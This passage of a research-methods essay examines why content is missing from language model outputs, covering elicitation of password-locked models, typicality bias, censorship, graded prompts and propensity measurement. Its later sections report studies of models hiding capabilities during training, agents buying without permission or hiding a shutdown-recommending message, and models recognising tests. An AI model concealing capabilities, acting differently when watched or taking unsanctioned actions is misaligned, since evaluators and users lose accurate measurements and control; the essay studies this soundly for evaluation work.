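Artificial models can also mislead in less obvious ways. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models without any unrelated conversations. This left such strong traces of the secret in the activations that methods for reading the activations worked unrealistically well. Deeb and Roger found signs of the opposite error. Unlearning may look more thorough when a model learned the facts in a separate round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in its original training, so experiments with planted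 facts could overstate how completely unlearning removes knowledge in practice.

Some evidence comes from models that researchers had not locked. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had trained them to withhold political facts. General honesty training raised the share of facts that one model revealed from 26% to 73%.

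The objection is most serious for a future model that conceals a capability as part of a plan. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and hold back elsewhere, or might avoid making the good attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Results from password-locked models are weak evidence about that case. Testers should not rely on a method against such a model if it cannot recover the hidden capability even from a simple password-locked model, but success on that test is only a minimum requirement.

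The objection is weaker for most content that is missing by default. As far as anyone knows, nobody trained the 13 models that never wrote "relatively" to avoid the word. A locked model is a harder case than a habit of style, so a method that works on locked models should work easily on such habits too.

### Rules for testers

Organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities have written guidelines based on this experience. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, UK AISI asks researchers to measure a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. It also asks them to report negative results so that colleagues know what has failed. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, includes elicitation experiments as a step in its guide for outside evaluators.

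Before evaluators cite a failed request as evidence, they should have tried as hard to get the model to succeed as their claim requires. UK AISI notes that people who might misuse a model differ in skill, expert knowledge and computing power. If a model fails after one plain request, a casual user would probably fail too, but someone who spent a month trying might succeed. According to research the institute cites, elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would.

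Testers who try many prompts also need questions they have not used before. If they try 50 prompts on the same questions and report the best score, some of the improvement will be due to chance. The evaluation organisation METR (formerly ARC Evals) recommended in March 2024 that testers develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. A much higher score on the first set suggests that the methods fit those tasks too closely.

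METR also sorts failures by how easy they would be to fix:

| Failure | Example | What the tester should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, but let it count on the test tasks |
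| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of its token budget | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and count what remains |

Spurious failures tend to recur in the same form, and an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct them. METR counts refusals as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Low scores even on easy tasks also suggest that the method of asking is the problem. Shigemura could have used these signs to sort the 15 failed requests for unexplained rescues.

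METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. It suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which would give testers at least a rough idea of s before they interpret a failure. It also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to find one.

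## Finding out why the content is missing

A successful request can rule out inability as the reason for an absence, but at least five other causes are possible, and each needs its own comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
| --- | --- |
| People rarely write it either | Count it in human texts written for the same task |
| The prompt gives no reason for it | Keep the model fixed and change the prompt |
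| Post-training made it less likely | Give the same prompts to the model before and after each stage of training |
| The sampling settings favour typical text | Keep the model and prompt fixed and change the settings |
| Developers trained the model to refuse | Ask about similar but harmless topics, and check that the model still holds the answer |

Several of these causes may apply at once. Post-training can make content rarer only if the model would otherwise have written it, so it helps to know how often people write such content.

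### How often people write it

Shigemura's 300 answers included 150 stories, none with an unexplained rescue. How surprising that is depends on how often people would write one from the same scenarios. If people ended 1% of their stories that way, a set of 150 would contain no such rescue 22% of the time, compared with about once in 2,200 sets if they did so in 5% of stories. By the rule of three, the absence of rescues is evidence of a difference between models and people only if the human rate is above about 2%. That threshold rises to about 10% if a model's five stories from one scenario count as a single observation.

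Nobody seems to have measured the human rate. The closest evidence comes from Russell and colleagues, who compared published short stories with model stories written from matching prompts. The models' stories more often ended in inner understanding or acceptance (47% against 27%), and more of them had no subplots (79% against 57%). A hero who learns to accept a problem doesn't need to be rescued from it, and a story without subplots has fewer minor characters who could bring the money.

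Other comparisons support this. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that most human stories leave something about their characters open at the end, while models more often give characters a definite conclusion. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described older models' stories as "homogeneously positive" and lacking in tension. If the hero is never in much danger, there is little reason to include an angel.

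Habits like these could make rescues rarer even if none of the training concerned rescues. In Russell and colleagues' data, external events at least partly drove the resolution in 54% of the human stories and 31% of the models'. Suppose one in 20 of those endings (an invented figure) was an unexplained rescue in both groups. Unexplained rescues would then end 2.7% of human stories and about 1.6% of model stories. The chance of finding none in a sample of 150 stories would be about 2% for people and 10% for models.

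Shigemura's count of zero rescues therefore holds up under these comparisons, because models that write tidy endings should write few rescues. But it is much weaker evidence that something removed rescues in particular.

A proper baseline would need human writers to work from the same ten scenarios, and annotators who do not know which stories humans wrote. Part of the work could start now because Russell and colleagues released their 51,336 model stories, though they withheld the human stories for copyright reasons.

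Many things besides rescues are also missing. *Echoes in AI* (2025) compared plots by measuring how often their elements recur when a model continues the same story many times. The models' plot elements kept recurring, even across different models, while human stories often contained elements that very rarely or never appeared in the models' output. If thousands of plot elements are missing, the absence of any one of them does not need its own explanation.

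### What models write without a topic

A model can leave content out simply because the prompt gives no reason to include it. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used prompts with almost no topic. They had 16 open models continue 36 short openings, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and where the assistant should reply. One of the 16 models, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the subjects of the resulting 256,000 texts. Because that model was also labelling its own texts, Kwon and Zou had a Claude model and a Gemini model relabel about an eighth of the collection, and the overall pattern was similar.

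The four model families had different defaults. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and about mathematics 24.6% of the time. Llama models wrote the most literature (9.1%), and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts, 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's.

A researcher who collected 300 such texts from GPT-OSS would probably find none about religion, while 300 from DeepSeek would contain about 14. Over half of GPT-OSS's texts are on code and mathematics, which leaves fewer on other topics, so the lack of religious texts is little reason to think that something in the model suppresses religion. Finding no texts on a topic in one family of models is also poor evidence about another family, although Shigemura's three models come from three different companies.

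Kwon and Zou make a similar point about law. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but they say it does not necessarily perform worse than other models on legal tests. This is very plausible, but they support it only by citing a legal benchmark from 2023, which is older than GPT-OSS.

Their study does not isolate the reason for the differences, because model families differ in both their original training data and their post-training. Models within a family, however, produced similar mixes of subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions of subjects, the two sizes of GPT-OSS had a similarity of 0.94. Two versions of Qwen3 235B, one trained to reason at length and one to answer directly, had a similarity of 0.93. Something a whole family shares, such as its training data, may therefore matter more than size or reasoning style. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam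 questions come from exam material in its training data, but they could not check.

They also ran a better-controlled experiment, in which 14 models each answered "Write a metaphor about time." 50 times with the chat template and 50 times without it. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The models and the request were the same in both cases, so the template caused the difference.

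This result is due partly to the prompt and partly to post-training, which shapes how a model responds in the chat format. A model that gets only "Let's think step by step." in that format tends to reply with a question about what the user wants to think about. Separating the two causes requires comparing the model before and after post-training.

### The same model before and after post-training

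Tülu 3 is useful for this because its makers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, and the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, is also public. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the answers were at each stage. Their diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of answers. It was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely.

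That large drop within one line of models is good evidence that post-training can make answers much more alike, but it doesn't show which content disappeared. Some of the base model's variety may also have had little value, because a base model whose answers go off topic gets a high diversity score too.

Post-training does not always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Depending on the model and the dataset, models wrote text that was less varied or more varied than the target data, and fine-tuning could bring it closer to the target in both cases. The paper also notes that training on preferences has tended to reduce variety. A researcher who suspects that post-training is the cause in a particular case therefore has to measure the content before and after it.

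### A preference for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a reason for the loss of variety. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so the raters whose preferences guide training may favour typical answers even when others are equally good. The researchers call this typicality bias and write the reward that raters give to an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

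Here r_true is how well the answer does the task, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability a base model assigns to the answer, used to measure how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters score more typical text higher even when it does the task equally well.

To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. Each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, so differences in helpfulness ratings had to come from something other than correctness. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. The effect is statistically very clear, but some of it may be a preference for clear writing, because the pairs were matched only on correctness and clearer answers may also be more probable.

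The next step is to see what such a reward does in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is known to be proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Inserting the reward above gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. Suppose a base model ends 99% of its stories in an ordinary way and 1% with an unexplained rescue, and raters consider the two endings equally good. If we treat each ending as a single answer and set γ = 2, the odds in favor of the ordinary ending rise from 99:1 to 99²:1, or 9,801:1. A sample of 150 stories would have no rescues 22% of the time before this training and 98% of the time after it.

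In this invented example, rescues almost disappeared because they were uncommon to begin with. Nobody objected to them, and no part of the training was about them. If raters also thought that miracles make weak endings, r_true would be lower for rescues and the second factor would reduce them further. Either account could explain why rescues are absent from the finished model.

The researchers then looked for a prompt that would restore the variety. Their method, which gives the paper its name, asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state in the remaining answers. With the new prompt, it answered "California" 5 times and named 20 states. At the DPO stage of Tülu 3, the method kept the diversity score at about 15%, two thirds of the base model's score.

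This recovery is strong evidence that the variety was still available, but weaker evidence for typicality bias as the cause. Much of the gain comes simply from asking for several answers together, as the diversity scores in *Verbalized Sampling* show:

| | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
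| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Once a model has written one joke about coffee, there is an obvious reason for the next one to be different, whatever made its most likely joke so probable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for a plain list, or worse. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them when asked to list up to 100 answers, and 77.6% with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*. The case for typicality bias therefore depends mainly on the ratings.

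### Sampling settings

After training, the software that runs a model can have much the same effect as typicality bias. Most systems have a temperature setting T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, odds of 99 to 1 between two words become 9,801 to 1, as in the training example.

Another common setting, top-p, can remove words altogether. With a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. Suppose a story so far ends with "and then came the", and the model gives "neighbour" a probability of 70%, "police" 25% and "angel" 5%. The first two add up to 95%, so "angel" is never chosen, although the model gave it one chance in 20.

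If a model's sampling settings are open, a researcher can easily test whether they are the cause by sampling again at temperature 1 with no cut-off and checking whether the content appears, or by reading the probabilities directly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, higher temperatures generally made poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more varied and somewhat worse. The paper's new prompt still balanced variety and quality better than a direct request across the temperatures tested, so sampling settings did not explain all of the sameness.

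Shigemura could not run this test because the web interfaces he used do not let users control the sampling. In some of the unexplained rescues, the models could have given the missing content a small probability that the software's sampling reduced to zero.

### Chinese models and political questions

The remaining cause is refusal, and there is often independent evidence that someone wanted the content suppressed. For example, China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban content such as incitement to subvert the socialist system and require companies to pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested whether models from China withhold political information.

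Researchers asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for most models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other five models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

The models from China may also have lacked the information. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much of it from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on Chinese text might have little information about a banned protest. They made two comparisons to test explanations other than deliberate restriction.

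One comparison was between questions in Chinese and questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the same model should do much better in English, where the information is easy to find. The models did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models. This is fairly good evidence that missing Chinese data is not the whole explanation. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how much English text about these events the companies had used, since they could have filtered that too.

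The other comparison used 30 of the questions, which covered less sensitive topics. The gap between the groups was much smaller on these, so a general tendency to refuse or a general lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. But this comparison does little to show whether the models lacked the data or withheld answers. Censors remove sensitive material from the internet and leave the rest, so a model that had merely learned from censored text would also do worse on the sensitive questions.

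Their method of counting refusals blurs the same distinction. They searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", but also for "I do not know" and "I do not have", which a model that lacked the information would use too. The method agreed with human and model judgements of non-response more than 90% of the time, but an honest "I do not know" also counts as a non-response. Llama2-uncensored had the highest refusal rate of the five models from outside China, which suggests that the phrases do not always indicate censorship.

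Wrong answers are equally hard to interpret. One model from China described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have learned to avoid the truth about him, or it may have had no information about him and made up an answer.

Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only one of the four tested in a version released before the rules took effect, refused least, but they note that its academic origins might explain that. Casademunt and colleagues provide evidence that Pan and Xu's study lacks. After they trained a censored model to be honest, it revealed far more facts. Honesty training does not teach facts about Chinese politics, so the model must already have held many of them.

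Even then, something other than the model may be blocking the answer. Pan and Xu sent most of their questions through APIs, but in manual tests they also found censorship of whole conversations and accounts. On Ernie Bot, some questions triggered a suggestion to change the subject, and the conversation then disappeared from the user's history. A researcher who saw only that the answer was missing could easily conclude that training was the cause when a separate filter had blocked it.

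Trained refusal and a preference for typical text also respond differently to a change of prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that six models refused 98.2% of 353 harmful requests when asked directly and 97.5% when asked for several answers with probabilities. The second prompt, which brought back 18 missing US states, had almost no effect on refusals. So if a list request easily recovers the content, trained refusal is unlikely to be why it was missing.

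### When "suppression" is the right word

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, show what a well-supported claim of suppression looks like. They studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small and old model, and followed it through training. One part of each layer in such a model adds up many fixed vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

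Each vector vᵢ makes certain words more likely. Its weight mᵢ depends on how well the model's current state x matches a second vector, the key kᵢ. The function σ reduces negative matches to almost nothing. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and used it to find vectors that promote insults and swear words. Subtracting one of these vectors while the model was writing made its text less toxic, so the vectors affected the output.

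They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors had hardly changed, but small changes throughout the model had shifted its state x so that it matched the vectors' keys less often. When the researchers multiplied seven of the keys by ten, the score went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

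"Suppression" is a fair description of this result because the researchers knew the rate before training, trained against this content specifically, and could undo the change without teaching the model anything. But the result covers only one small model and one kind of content. Swear words are single tokens, so they are easier to trace than a plot event that takes several paragraphs, and other training methods may leave less of the original ability in place.

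Few researchers can examine a model in this way, and using the word does not require it. But the word implies that the model would have produced the content more often if something identifiable had not held it back. A low default rate and a successful request do not establish this, since both occur with religion in GPT-OSS's texts and also with Vermont when a model is asked to name one US state.

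It also matters whether the cause affected only this content or all unusual content. According to the formula for typicality bias, if raters consider two endings equally good and the base model writes them equally often, the bias should reduce both by the same factor. A researcher could compare the unexplained rescue with endings matched on both measures, such as ones in which the hero wakes from a dream or discovers a twin, and track how often the model writes each during post-training.

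Suppose that 2% of the base model's stories end with a rescue and 2% end with twins. If both fall to 0.1% after post-training, the model's plots have become narrower, and rescues have become rarer along with other uncommon endings. If rescues fall to 0.1% but twins only to 1.5%, post-training probably suppressed rescues, or something closely related such as religion. Shigemura's "generation-time selection" would then be a reasonable name for this.

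Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 would both suit this experiment, and OLMo 3's training data is also public. The base model has not learned to follow instructions, so it would need the opening of a story to continue, and the later versions should get the same opening. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the three models in Shigemura's study because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the base versions.

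## Varying the prompt in steps between default and request

Researchers who cannot get earlier versions of a model can still change the prompt, which works on any chatbot. Many ordinary requests, such as for a ghost story or a bedtime story about a guardian angel, fall between default generation and an extraction prompt. Researchers who compare only those two extremes learn little about how often a rescue would appear in stories written for the requests in between.

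Shigemura describes his story prompts as providing "maximal permissibility" for unrealistic content. One of them asks for a short story about a character who faces an unexpected challenge, which doesn't rule out a miracle, but a writer could easily take it as a request for a realistic story. His only other prompts about rescues asked outright for examples, so he has no data on prompts that explicitly allow a miracle or hint at one.

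### One story task at five levels

Suppose a researcher starts from prompts such as "Write a short story about a baker who cannot pay the rent" and adds one sentence:

| Level | Added sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | None |
| Permitted | "The solution may be supernatural or unexplained." |
| Genre | "Write it as a saint's legend." |
| Requested | "I would like an unexplained event to solve the problem." |
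| Required | "An unexplained event must solve the problem, and nothing else may help." |

The researcher writes 200 scenarios and has each model write one story per scenario at each of the five levels, for a total of 1,000 stories per model. Because every level uses the same scenarios, a difference between levels cannot come from the scenarios. With 200 stories per level, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and if the count is zero, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the true rate rises from 2% at one level to 8% at the next, the study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher should also write several versions of each added sentence and spread them over the scenarios, because one odd wording could produce a jump by itself.

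Before generating any stories, the researcher decides what counts as a success. A story might count if the decisive help comes from a supernatural power or from an event the story gives no cause for. The rule should also settle borderline cases, such as a stranger with money who is revealed in the last line to be the baker's uncle.

The researcher then removes remarks such as "Here is your saint's legend", and two raters label all the stories in random order without being told which model or prompt produced them. The raters will still recognise some legends. Cohen's kappa was useless for Shigemura's 300 answers because every label was "absent", but here the higher levels should produce many rescues. If the raters agree on 94% of the stories and each marks 46% as containing a rescue, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.88. Easy stories at the lowest and highest levels can inflate kappa,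 so the researcher should also report agreement for each level and show how the results change if all disputed stories count as rescues or none do.

### Three patterns with the same end points

Here are invented results for three models, as the percentage of stories with an unexplained rescue:

| Level | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permitted | 62 | 9 | 0 |
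| Genre | 68 | 28 | 1 |
| Requested | 91 | 61 | 88 |
| Required | 97 | 93 | 96 |

A check that used only the neutral and required prompts would show almost no difference between these models, because all three hardly ever write a rescue under the neutral prompt and nearly always write one when the prompt requires it.

Model A's rate of supernatural rescues jumps as soon as the prompt permits one. The model seems to treat the neutral prompt as ruling rescues out, so a single remark from a user that magic is allowed could be enough to produce them. But permission can also work as a hint, since people seldom mention that a solution "may be supernatural" unless they would like one. To check this, the researcher could permit something equally unusual, such as help from a talking animal. If talking animals then appear in 60% of the stories, the model probably treats any "may" as a request, and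 the jump is not specific to rescues.

Model B's rescue rate rises gradually, as one would expect if each prompt makes a rescue fit the story somewhat better. Its results don't suggest a rule that a certain word switches off, but an average can hide such a switch. At the genre level, every scenario might have a 28% chance of a rescue, or 28% of the scenarios might always produce one and the rest never. Generating 20 stories for each of 20 scenarios would distinguish these cases.

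Model C rarely writes a miraculous rescue unless the prompt requests one, even in a genre full of miracles. Of the three models, it best supports a forecast that rescues will be rare in ordinary use. Its results also make suppression more plausible, especially with a human comparison. If people writing saints' legends from the same scenarios used a miracle 60% of the time, imitation of human writing would hardly explain the model's 1%. The researcher would still need other evidence to tell whether post-training was responsible.

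If the rate stayed at, say, 40% even when the prompt required the behavior, that would suggest a problem with ability or willingness, and reading the failed stories could show which.

The researcher should also define a jump in advance, for instance as a single step that makes up more than half of the total rise. By this rule, Model A jumps at permission (62 of 97 points) and Model C at the request (87 of 96), while Model B has no jump because its largest step is 33 of 92. These results depend on which prompt levels the researcher chose. Adding three more prompts between "neutral" and "permitted" might divide Model A's jump into several smaller steps.

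### Graded instructions for a shopping agent

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) uses graded prompts to study when AI shopping agents buy something without asking the user. Its five standing instructions range from telling the agent to buy only if it is certain, and otherwise ask, to telling it to just buy the best match. The paper ranks them by increasing autonomy, without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

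To see how much behaviour depended on wording alone, they also reworded the basic instruction in 24 ways that kept its meaning and made eight "placebo" edits to irrelevant details such as clause order. These edits serve the same purpose as the irrelevant sentence in a paired test and would also suit the story experiment.

Two observations by Shimizu and colleagues apply to graded prompts in general. First, a default prompt can leave no room for the behaviour under study. When a prompt asked the agent only to suggest an option, the agent stopped at a recommendation, which hid any tendency to buy too readily. Second, the choice of success rule can greatly change a model's result. Shimizu and colleagues counted an agent as committing to a purchase once it put the item in the cart. By that rule, Llama 4 Maverick committed in 77% of cases where the product information was missing or contradictory.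 The figure would have been 10% if they had counted only agents that went on to the checkout. A researcher who chose between these rules after seeing the results could report either a high or a low rate for that model.

### A mathematical model of propensity

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built a model for measuring how far prompts move a tendency. Because a tendency can be too weak or too strong, they give each question a band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The model usually succeeds if its propensity θ falls inside the band:

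P(success) = σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ)) / σ(sr)²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and r = (u − l)/2 is half the width of the band. The first factor falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the second when θ is too high. Dividing by σ(sr)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope is s = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a basic steepness. The slope is larger for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to 0.5 at both limits.

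With a = 1 and a band from −2 to 4, a model at the middle of the band (θ = 1) always succeeds. The success rate is 52% at θ = −2, 6% at θ = −4, and about 20% at θ = 5.

If too much of the tendency can never hurt, u goes to infinity. The second factor and the divisor then both approach 1, s approaches a, and the formula becomes

P(success) = σ(a(θ − l))

This is the two-parameter logistic model that researchers commonly use for capabilities, with l as the question's difficulty. It adds an adjustable slope to the Rasch model from the study of local languages. Capability is thus a special case of the new model, in which the band has no upper limit.

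Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 language models on about 350 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies. They chose easy questions so that lack of ability would seldom cause a wrong answer. System prompts asked for seven levels of each tendency, from −3 to +3, and the researchers also ran the models without a system prompt. For each condition they found the θ that made the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The results include both steps and slopes:

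| Level in the prompt | GPT-4o, preference for red over blue | Gemma 3 27B, speaking beyond its knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −2.83 | −1.72 |
| −2 | −2.32 | −1.54 |
| −1 | 0.13 | −0.86 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| +1 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| +2 | 2.47 | 1.22 |
| +3 | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| No system prompt | −0.76 | −0.17 |

Gemma's tendency rose steadily, while GPT-4o's colour preference barely moved between −1 and +1 and jumped outside that range. The wording of the prompts may have caused part of this jump. For example, the prompt for strong risk aversion tells the model to take the safe option unless the risky one has a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. A model that follows such a rule will change its answers abruptly.

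In the last row, GPT-4o scored 0.24 when told to have no preference between red and blue, but it leaned towards blue without a system prompt. An instruction to be neutral therefore can't replace measuring the model's default behaviour as a baseline.

The researchers then tested whether information about propensities helps predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text. For half of the questions, the passage did not contain the answer, and the correct response was to admit that. A statistical program predicted each model's successes from 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands. Its accuracy was measured by a ranking score like the one for probes, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding each question's band for speaking beyond one's knowledge raised the average score from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70, depending on the system prompt. Adding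 the bands for the other three tendencies did not consistently raise it further.

On six existing tests not designed around a propensity, adding propensities to the ability ratings gave a gain of 0.019 when the program predicted results on a test it had not seen, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models. When the program had already seen other questions from the same tests, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Propensities therefore carry some information that ability ratings miss, but most of the predictive power on these tasks came from the ability ratings.

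One propensity score per model cannot describe the story experiment. If each model has a single θ and each prompt a single difficulty, the capability formula makes the ratio between two models' odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not) the same at every level. But Model A's odds of writing a rescue are 1.4 times Model C's at the request and about 210 times Model C's in the saint's legend. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate θ separately for each prompt, which preserves this difference.

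### A set of questions for 28 propensities

Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and cooperativeness, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026). They published 8,376 questions, each with a band on the scale from −3 to +3. To place a model on the scale, a tester shifts its behavior with graded system prompts, scores its answers and estimates θ with the formula.

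The higher the stakes of a question, the stronger a bias has to be to cause a mistake. One guide to rating cooperativeness describes an AI that can either process data on a shared computing cluster or work alone, which would make it miss a deadline and lose a $500 fee. In another example, an AI anaesthetist must either share a patient's heart rate with the AI surgeon or let the patient die. If a model works alone in the first case but shares the heart rate in the second, its bias is strong enough to make it lose $500 but not to make it let a patient die, which puts the bias between −1 and −2.

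Nobody has yet validated the bands against real behaviour. One language model wrote the questions to fit chosen bands, and another rated them without seeing those bands. The ratings matched the intended bands exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. Since both models worked from the same written descriptions of each propensity, their agreement shows that the set is consistent but not that the bands are right. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this and did not estimate any model's propensity. Each question's intended band reaches one end of the scale, so a single question can detect either too little or too much of a tendency, but not both.

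### Changing many features at once

A ladder of prompts changes several features at once. For example, the story prompt drops the explicit permission and adds saints between "permitted" and "genre". Researchers can estimate the effect of each feature by varying them independently in a factorial experiment.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this at UK AISI with 23 language models and 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned" behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. The researchers varied 12 features, including these:

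| Feature | Example of a change | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | The system prompt gives the AI a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict | Messages show the company turning against that goal | Among the largest |
| Ban on misbehaviour | The prompt forbids actions the user would not want | Among the largest |
| Independence | The prompt encourages acting alone or consulting people | Among the largest |
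| Efficacy | The misbehaviour would or would not achieve anything | Small |
| Reasoning tag | A different label marks the model's reasoning | Very small |

The other six were threats to the AI, human oversight, the claimed privacy of its reasoning, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material and the date. All 12 together allow more than seven million combinations. Instead of testing every one, the researchers drew the value of each feature at random and collected 628,653 samples. They then fitted a logistic regression:

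odds of unsanctioned behaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The intercept b sets the base rate for a given model and workplace, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Changing a feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, the odds ratio. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but their odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. Odds ratios are therefore useful for rare behaviour, where a small absolute change can be a large relative one.

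As an invented example, suppose that in the story experiment the neutral rate is 1%, permission multiplies the odds by 4, and the genre multiplies them by 8. The rate would then be about 4% with permission alone, 7.5% with the genre alone, and 24% with both. If the actual rate with both were 60%, the two features would be strengthening each other, which the simple formula cannot represent. Järviniemi and colleagues searched only briefly for such interactions and found no significant ones.

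The largest effects are hard to interpret because four of the workplaces were ambiguous. Without them, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. Much of the original effect came from a scenario in which the user asks the AI to email a colleague to oppose a purchase of computer chips. Claude 4.5 models often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, as a careful human assistant might. This counted as unsanctioned because they had not followed a time-sensitive instruction.

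The experiment also began with a problem seen in the two-step check. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the workplaces, so they modified the workplaces until some appeared. This can exaggerate the effect of whatever a researcher was testing at the time, just as the best score among many prompts is partly due to chance. To limit this bias, they tested each modification on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

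Some differences between models appear only when the prompt pushes them towards a particular choice. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had AI agents choose between two products, with or without a nudge towards one of them. Each product was the target for half of the agents, so they should pick the target 50% of the time without a nudge, whatever they prefer. A preselected default multiplied the odds of choosing the target by about 12, and social influence multiplied them by about 28. Turning on the models' reasoning made no clear difference without a nudge, but it changed the effects of the two nudges in opposite directions.

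### Models that recognise a test

All of these experiments rely on a model treating a test prompt like a real one. A model might behave differently when it detects a test, and changing the prompt may make detection more likely. If a goal conflict makes a model more likely to detect the test, and the model behaves better when it does, the experiment will underestimate the effect of a goal conflict in real use.

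Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning, where they could read it, for signs that the models recognised a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated or suspected that it was in a test or an artificial scenario in 46% of the transcripts they checked, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. Haiku's rate ranged from 11% in some workplaces to 96% in another. A goal conflict at most doubled the odds of such a remark, less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that test recognition may limit how well their results transfer to real use. They also considered estimating its effect on unsanctioned behaviour, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way.

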